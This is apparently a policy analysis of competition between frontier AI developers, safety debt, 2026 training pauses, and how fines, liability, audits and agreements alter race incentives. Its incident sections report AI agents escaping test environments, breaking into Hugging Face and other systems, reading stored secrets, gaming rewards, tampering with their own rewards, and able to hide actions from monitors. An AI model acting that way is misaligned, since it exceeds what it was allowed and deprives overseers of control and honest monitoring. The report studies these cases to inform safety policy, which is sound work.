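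A common measure would help prevent this, and OpenAI now wants one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had called for developers to agree on how to measure progress and on how monitoring must improve before each threshold.

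OpenAI's stated reason is the competitive disadvantage of pausing work on its most capable models in September. It argues that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals. It also asked other leading developers to join it in declaring that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. But perplexity measures what a model can do, not how well its developer guards it, so companies would still need a way to compare their safeguards.

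#### Public notice and the burden of proof

Public notice makes it harder for a company to lower its safeguards quietly and blame a rival later. Outsiders can check whether the rival did what the company claims. But if other companies' policies also let them lower safeguards in response to a rival, the notice gives them the proof they need to do so. OpenAI's clause sets no waiting period between announcing a change and making it. A wait of a few weeks would give governments and customers more chance to object.

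The burden of proof probably matters more. OpenAI may use its lowering clause only if it has proof that a rival has been careless, so it can't use the clause to lower its safeguards when it knows little. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. It warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell and will have to use its judgement. AI companies usually know little about what their rivals are building, and in that situation Anthropic's appendix places it under no firm obligation to delay.

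## What developers did when safety work and release dates conflicted

It is easy to find AI developers that were late with safety work. It is much harder to show that they were late because of a rival, and the argument for releasing early is about rivals. To blame competition for a delay, one needs evidence that:

1. the work was due, because the system's capabilities already called for it.
2. the developer cut the work, postponed it or went ahead without it.
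3. a rival was the reason, so that a developer without competitors would have done the work on time.

A developer that goes ahead without safety work that is due accumulates safety debt, whatever its motives. But a company with no competitors could do the same through carelessness or by misjudging what its models could do, and the prisoner's dilemma would not explain that. Evidence of motive is also the hardest kind to get, because companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a launch date, and the people who do discuss those reasons have often left the company after a disagreement.

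### Shortened tests in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May as planned. The testers had about a week. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The team apparently finished the tests, so OpenAI shortened the work rather than skipping it. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI chose the date with a rival in mind, though a company may also choose such a date for publicity when its safety work is complete.

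The dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team is harder to classify. OpenAI set the team up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that share. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI that month. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) recounts Leike's argument that the company had put product development ahead of its safety culture and processes. Sam Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI broke a promise. But safety debt covers only work that an existing system needs, and much of the team's research was preparation for systems that nobody had built. Leike also blamed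 products in general, and even a company without rivals would want to sell products.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can run and score, but automation doesn't help much with dangers that take people time to discover. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

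### The missed warnings at OpenAI

The evidence from 2026 is better, because the companies published much of it themselves. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safeguards for customers switched off so that the test would measure their full ability. The models got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI traces the warning signs back to May:

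- In late May, an internal team noticed agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of a service inside the research environment. They took that service offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July.
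- On 8 July, agents began to get past the controls again, and by 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

The company concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. It ran automated monitors over the reasoning and actions of some models, concentrating on the work it thought riskiest. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

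One might object that this work wasn't due until OpenAI knew what its models could do. But whether a system needs a safeguard depends on its capabilities, not on whether anyone has noticed them, and by late May somebody at OpenAI had noticed. Nor was the company waiting for a scientific breakthrough. By 18 August, less than a month after it contained the incident, it required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on its strongest models. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.)

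Cost may have been one reason for the gap. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a developer with a fixed budget can do about 17 per cent less of that work. A developer in a close race would be reluctant to give this up, but so would any company that pays for its own computers. OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals as a reason, and the decision on 27 June has a simpler explanation. OpenAI seems to have failed to put together what its own teams knew, rather than weighed a known danger against a competitor's release date. At the time of the July fixes, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages.

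### Anthropic's backlog

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, explains that somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

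This way of checking can miss a lot. On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Business Standard reports that the company then expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts.

Anthropic's account of its training shows how postponed safety work can build up. The company builds large numbers of environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. If a task is badly designed, a model may cheat to get the reward, and training then reinforces the cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

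Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time". This was similar to the technical debt Cunningham described, which slowed programmers down, but here it also weakened a safeguard.

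When Anthropic stopped to check, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. To find out how much harm such faults could do, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The researchers had picked only faulty environments, so the experiment exaggerates what the company's ordinary training would produce. But it shows that a model can learn to misbehave when vetting is postponed, and that behaviour is presumably harder to remove than the faults in the environments would have been.

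Anthropic suspects that its remaining faults contributed to the July incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause. It doesn't explain why it was building environments so quickly. The obvious reason is that more environments make better models, which win customers from OpenAI and Google. A company without rivals would also want better models, but it would have less reason to build environments faster than its reviewers could check them.

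### What departing staff alleged

Former employees have said much more about motives. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on the first stage of training. He wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

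Coxon also wrote, in posts that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reproduced in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed how serious the risks are. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, which is the argument about rivals that opens this report. If he is right, better evidence of danger might slow OpenAI down, but Anthropic would need evidence about what its rivals will do.

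In October, Coxon told New York City lawmakers that AI companies follow a startup motto, "move fast, break things, fix them later" (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). He thought the motto suited a photo-sharing app but not the most powerful technology ever built.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time to join METR, which evaluates AI models independently. He accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" as they race and warned that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't have a plan yet.

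These people had good access, and Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt, since he reportedly left about two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares. But he trained models and may not have known how managers decided what to monitor. None of the three publicly identified a specific test or safeguard that a company had dropped because of a rival. Their evidence is about the companies' general attitude, and a company with the wrong attitude can still do a given piece of work on time.

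More specific evidence may exist inside the companies. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, recalls a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, who works on policy at OpenAI, told the lawmakers that she hadn't been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was why the researchers were fired, but that the company has strong policies against retaliation. If employees expect retaliation anyway, outsiders will learn about postponed safety work mainly when something goes wrong.

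At the same hearing, company representatives called safety their highest priority. Dwyer also said that developers should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep the models under human control, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

Judged by the three requirements, the cases come out as follows:

| Case | Was the work due? | Did the developer put it off? | Was a rival the reason? |
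|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Yes | Shortened, apparently not skipped | Only the launch date suggests it |
| Computing power for Superalignment | Partly, since much of it was for future systems | Yes, according to press reports | Leike blamed products, not rivals |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Yes | Less time, though OpenAI says testing became more efficient | Anonymous sources say so |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by its own account | No direct evidence |
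| Anthropic's vetting of environments, 2026 | Yes | Vetting fell behind, by its own account | No direct evidence |
| Anthropic's containment of outside tests, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by its own account | No direct evidence |

The companies' reports are good evidence that safety debt existed, but they contain little about its causes. Former staff are good witnesses to the rivalry between companies, though not to any single decision. It is reasonable to suspect that competition contributed to most of these cases, but none of them proves it. The shortened tests of 2025 are the strongest evidence.

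### The pauses of 2026

A developer that treated racing as a dominant strategy would never slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026.

| When | What the developer held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of a training run | 3 days of training | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | About a month | Vetting had fallen behind |
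| April to early summer | Anthropic stopped work on most new product features and moved about 150 engineers | Until each team met its security targets | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defences |
| July and August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Longer than the two-week pause | The break-in, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities |
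| August | Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Its models' intrusions |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| Autumn | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently still held back in mid-November | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards |

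None of these was a general halt. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, and apparently kept working on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic also paused its external security tests, but paused its internal ones only briefly.

#### Restraint or repayment?

Most of the pauses in the table followed an accident or the discovery of a fault. The developer had gone ahead without some safeguard and stopped to put it in place only after something went wrong. Because events forced the developer to do safety work it had put off, such a pause is weaker evidence of restraint than a decision to wait before anything has gone wrong.

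A selfish company could easily have paused too. OpenAI's agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems as well, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general then sent the company a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would have looked bad to investors. A developer will hold back whatever its rival does if it expects enough harm to itself from its own carelessness, and the incidents probably made both companies expect more. They could therefore pause without expecting anyone to follow.

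This still counts against the claim, used to justify putting off safety work, that waiting prevents nothing. When OpenAI shut down the test that had led to the break-in, it stopped its own agents from attacking anyone else, and no rival's behaviour could undo that benefit. Both companies also slowed down somewhat within weeks, before any new rules existed, which counts against Tan's prediction that a smaller disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it led to new rules.

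Not every case was a reaction to an accident. OpenAI insisted that its new measures were part of a wider tightening as models grow more capable, and not simply a response to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The delay to Astra supports this to some extent. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI slowed its development on 7 August because the company's own tests suggested it might be too good at hacking. An official confirmed that OpenAI also told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI's written policy already required stronger safeguards for a model with Critical capabilities, and the break-in less than a month before must have made that requirement harder to ignore.

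Anthropic's measures in April are better evidence, because they came about three months before the company found its first intrusion. Managers took engineers off products that would have earned money and told them not to return until they had met strict targets, which most teams had done by early summer. Researchers also moved to security work. No regulator or scandal forced Anthropic to do this. But the company was catching up on vetting that had already fallen behind, and it feared theft by well-resourced attackers, which would have hurt the company itself. The effort also overlooked the tests run by outside partners, where the July intrusions occurred.

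#### What the pauses cost, and who could see them

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company's account includes a figure for lost revenue. Outsiders have no good way to estimate one, because a delay of a few weeks loses some sales permanently and only postpones others.

The two companies' pauses overlapped in August, which should have put each at less of a disadvantage, since neither falls behind the other if both slow down by the same amount. But OpenAI could hardly have counted on Anthropic pausing too. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some of its training.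 It told Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it had needed time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

For part of the summer, each company was holding back while its rival knew little about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown leads a rival to slow down too only if the rival can see it. A company that pauses quietly and announces it afterwards gets the safety work done but loses the chance to influence anyone else. Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait, such as not wanting to publicise a weakness before fixing it. But its statement on 19 August gave OpenAI the impression that no one else was pausing, which in a stag hunt is a reason to start racing again.

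### After the restart

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. About three weeks later, a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October, in a statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

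That account makes the August repairs look incomplete. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had removed many of the connections that might let a model reach the internet, but it had kept some for routine tasks such as logging. It then had teams of its own agents attack the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost all the services it had kept, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these and decided to train its most capable models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It had evidently resumed training in August with much of its safety work unfinished, though it may not have known this.

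Outsiders cannot yet be sure how much remains to be fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group that studies AI safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier trial review had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and some presumably had to spend time and money checking their own systems.

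OpenAI has also changed its view of when safety work should happen. On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In the argument for releasing early, safety work comes later. But OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and it restarted training three days later, so the resumed runs presumably had to meet a lower standard.

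In November OpenAI wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time. It still launched GPT-6 Cyber the same month. Keeping a nearly finished product off the market is more expensive than stopping a training run for 11 days, and it is closer to the choice in the numbered argument.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model that autumn, by six weeks according to the title of StanislavKrym's post. Its policy didn't require the delay, so it looks more voluntary than the August repairs, even if the summer's incidents had made it easier to justify. If a developer is three months ahead and its rivals keep going, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of its lead, and a six-week pause uses up nearly half.

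## Rules and agreements that change the incentives

The companies chose most of the pauses of 2026 themselves, so they could end them at any time. A rival has more reason to rely on a law or an agreement, as long as developers don't gain by breaking it. In the running example with a harm of 12, two careful developers get 60 each, a lone accelerator gets 68 while its careful rival gets 28, and two accelerators get 48 each. A remedy can change these payoffs by shrinking the prize for being first, reducing the speed gained by skipping safety work, or making the developer bear more of the harm. It can also let rivals see a breach sooner.

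### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a regulator fines every developer that accelerates. A developer facing a careful rival gains 8 by accelerating, so a fine above 8 makes mutual restraint stable. A developer facing an accelerating rival gains 20 by accelerating too, so only a fine above 20 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If the fine is between 8 and 20, a developer should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

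| Fine | Game | Confidence needed that the rival will be careful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough |
| 10 | Coordination game | 83% |
| 14 | Coordination game | 50% |
| 18 | Coordination game | 17% |
| 25 | Being careful is dominant | None |

With a fine of 5, both developers accelerate and pay it. A fine of 10 makes an agreement possible, but only between developers that already trust each other a good deal.

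These figures hold only if the regulator catches every breach. If it catches half of them, the two thresholds for the fine double, from 8 and 20 to 16 and 40. If it catches one in ten, they rise to 80 and 200. The company in the earlier example was worth only 120, so it couldn't pay 200. Even if each fine took everything the company had, the regulator would have to catch more than one breach in six to make restraint its best choice whatever the rival did.

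False accusations raise the thresholds further, because a developer that can be fined even when it is careful has less reason to be careful. If the regulator catches half of the breaches but also fines 10 per cent of careful developers, the thresholds are 20 and 50.

Other rules could reduce the difference in payoff between first and second place, or the advantage of accelerating. With a harm of 12, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma if a careful developer's chance of beating an accelerating one rises from 0.25 to above 0.35, or if the winner has to give the runner-up more than 16 units, which brings that difference below 48. Unlike a large enough fine, however, these changes don't make restraint worthwhile against a rival that accelerates anyway, as long as accelerating still brings any advantage.

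### Liability, fines and audits

Liability works like a fine that a company pays only when something goes wrong. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks it already gives companies enough reason to be careful. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

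He may be right about accidents that a company can survive. Suppose a careless release has a 25 per cent chance of an accident that does 100 units of harm to strangers. If the developer always has to pay for it, its expected bill is 25, enough to make restraint the best choice whatever its rival does. If victims can prove who was responsible only half the time, the expected bill falls to 12.5, and restraint is stable only between developers that trust each other.

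Liability is much weaker against the largest disasters. The harm of 12 in the running example came from a 10 per cent chance that the company would lose everything. Courts can't take more from a company that has already lost everything, so full liability for the same catastrophe wouldn't change the table. A penalty for skipping safety work therefore has to come before the disaster, while the company can still pay.

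The European Union's AI Act allows for penalties of this kind by letting the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these powers. In the running example, suppose that coming first instead of second is worth $40 billion to a company with an annual turnover of $60 billion. The thresholds of 8 and 20 units are then $4 billion and $10 billion, and the largest possible fine is $1.8 billion, which is too small to change the game on its own.

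The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could matter far more. Suppose Europe accounts for a quarter of the winner's prize, and an accelerated model can't be sold there. The payoff from accelerating against a careful rival then falls from 68 to about 49, well below the 60 from restraint. Against an accelerating rival it falls from 48 to about 36, still above the 28 from restraint. Europe would have to account for more than 40 per cent of the prize for the threat of withdrawal to make restraint the better choice in both cases.

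Mandatory audits, the approach of Illinois's SB 315, mainly raise the share of breaches detected. If an audit raises that share from 10 to 50 per cent, the fine needed to keep restraint stable falls from 80 to 16. But an auditor who can't impose penalties doesn't change the payoffs in a single round, even by detecting every breach.

American regulators are looking to existing laws for penalties. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering how liability law might apply to them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants new safety rules to leave civil liability in place, so that a company that follows them still pays for harm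 caused by its negligence. If compliance protected a company from lawsuits, a weak safety law could leave it with less to lose from causing harm than it has now.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An independent evaluator working inside a company can notice skipped safety work before a release, when rivals and regulators are usually unaware of it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees.

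Anthropic has given the outside evaluator METR fairly generous terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

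Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. The penalty calculation depends on the fraction of breaches they catch, and nobody knows yet whether that is nearer to a tenth or a half.

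The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The article adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These objections don't show that a particular finding is wrong, but a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to believe the findings, and that would be easier if a public body had picked the evaluator.

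Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. This is correct for a single round of the game, where detection without a fine changes nothing, but too strong for repeated rounds. Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden development shows that earlier detection can sustain restraint through the threat of a rival's response. For this to work, METR has to publish quickly and be able to report how fast a company is moving as well as how safely.

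### What the companies proposed and what they signed

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 came from employees, not their companies. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that it had 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Its request for government support doesn't commit anyone, including the signatories, to do anything.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the letter's phrase on 12 September and turned it into a plan with three steps:

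1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. An article in the Argentine outlet Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), objects that letting others watch is not slowing down. That's fair, although the later steps need something like the first, because companies can't keep to a shared limit that nobody can check. Amodei describes the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He wants to use the extra time for alignment research, and thinks even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

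His rivals answered within hours. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases may have been safe, but they show that a company can endorse pacing without committing to much.

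Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and chose voluntary promises. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. Each company promises to monitor its models in training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results and enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, and the committees responsible for enforcing repairs are part of the companies they oversee.

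The accord became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to tell whether each company has met these dates, which could embarrass any that hasn't. The FTC might also take an interest in a company that advertises its compliance but doesn't comply. The accord still doesn't limit how fast any company may develop AI.

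By the end of November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes these elements for a federal law:

- Companies would assess risks before they start training a frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.
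- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet safety and security standards for that level.

The power to block a model is the strongest of these because it can remove everything a company would gain from an accelerated release. The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If every company has to wait, a company that skips safety work gains less time over its rivals. But the wait begins when training ends, so companies still benefit from finishing training first, unless the authorities also require safety work during training.

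Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety research. It will also extend the six-week delay to its next model if its safeguards aren't ready by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. This goes further than anything he committed to in September, but 14 days is much shorter than the two or three months he wants the law to require.

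| Proposal or promise | What it calls for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Government support for international pacing | Nothing |
| Amodei's first step, September | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them |
| Amodei's other steps, September | Limits shared by companies, then by governments | Nothing |
| White House accord, September | Monitoring, an outside auditor and board review | Six companies have promised these, with no penalty for failing |
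| Amodei's principles, November | A federal law | Nothing unless Congress passes one |

Congress had passed no such law by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), and that may improve the chances of a law. Some legislators want much more than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. If governments could enforce the ban, the fear of coming second would no longer be a reason to race.

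### Competition law

Companies may break the law by agreeing to slow down. American competition law, chiefly the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output, and a court could treat a pacing agreement as one of these. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. In the running example, an agreement raises each company's payoff from 48 to 60. If the legal risk of signing lowers a company's payoff by more than 12, the company will prefer to race.

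Even before Amodei's essay, people within the companies worried that working together would attract regulators' attention, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on pace. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

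Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from officials of both parties who doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any company with a concrete concern.

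The officials and the companies are partly talking about different things. In 2014 the two agencies said that competitors could share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning would probably cover a warning that a certain kind of training teaches models to cheat. That guidance doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on when to train or release their models. Timing matters most in the race, and a cartel would also want to control it.

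Sacks's simpler answer is that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission because they are the frontier. This is good advice if each company already prefers to be careful, or if the game is a coordination game and each can see what the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that follows it must accept a payoff of 28 in the hope that its rival won't take 68. The companies' pauses show that they can sometimes slow down alone, but those pauses lasted weeks and mostly followed accidents.

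A law that sets the pace largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey a regulator haven't made an agreement with each other. It also covers companies that don't want to cooperate, which is why Amodei thinks regulation is the most effective method. A waiver would let willing companies talk but would do nothing about the rest.

### Protection for incumbents

A company that asks for regulation of its own industry may be trying to keep competitors out. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and says its requirements are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb. Fixed costs are indeed a larger burden for small companies. A $20 million audit is 0.04 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

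Amodei replies that Anthropic designs its proposals to burden the largest companies more than their challengers. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, he cites California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which he says exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for others. Those exemptions answer much of the objection, and readers can check them in the text of a bill without guessing at anyone's motives.

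Size thresholds would also let a small company with a dangerous model escape the rules, and one careless newcomer can be enough to start a race among established companies. Safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover dangerous newcomers and exempt harmless ones, but somebody would have to test each model to see whether it crossed the threshold. The best compromise would probably be a cheap screening test for everyone and an expensive audit only for models that fail it.

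Freedom Bunker reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator that favours one company could halt that company's rivals, which would give companies a reason to compete for influence over the regulator. Amodei does want the authorities to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. Court review of their decisions would help, though a race might be over before the lawsuits ended.

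### Developers outside the agreement

Rules that bind only some developers can leave the careful ones worse off. Suppose a fine of 25 applies to one of the two companies in the running example but not to its rival in another country. The first company is then careful, but the rival still accelerates. The careful company gets 28 instead of 48, and the rival gets 68. The fine still removes one developer's share of the danger if each careless release adds its own harm, but it only changes who wins if one careless release does all the harm.

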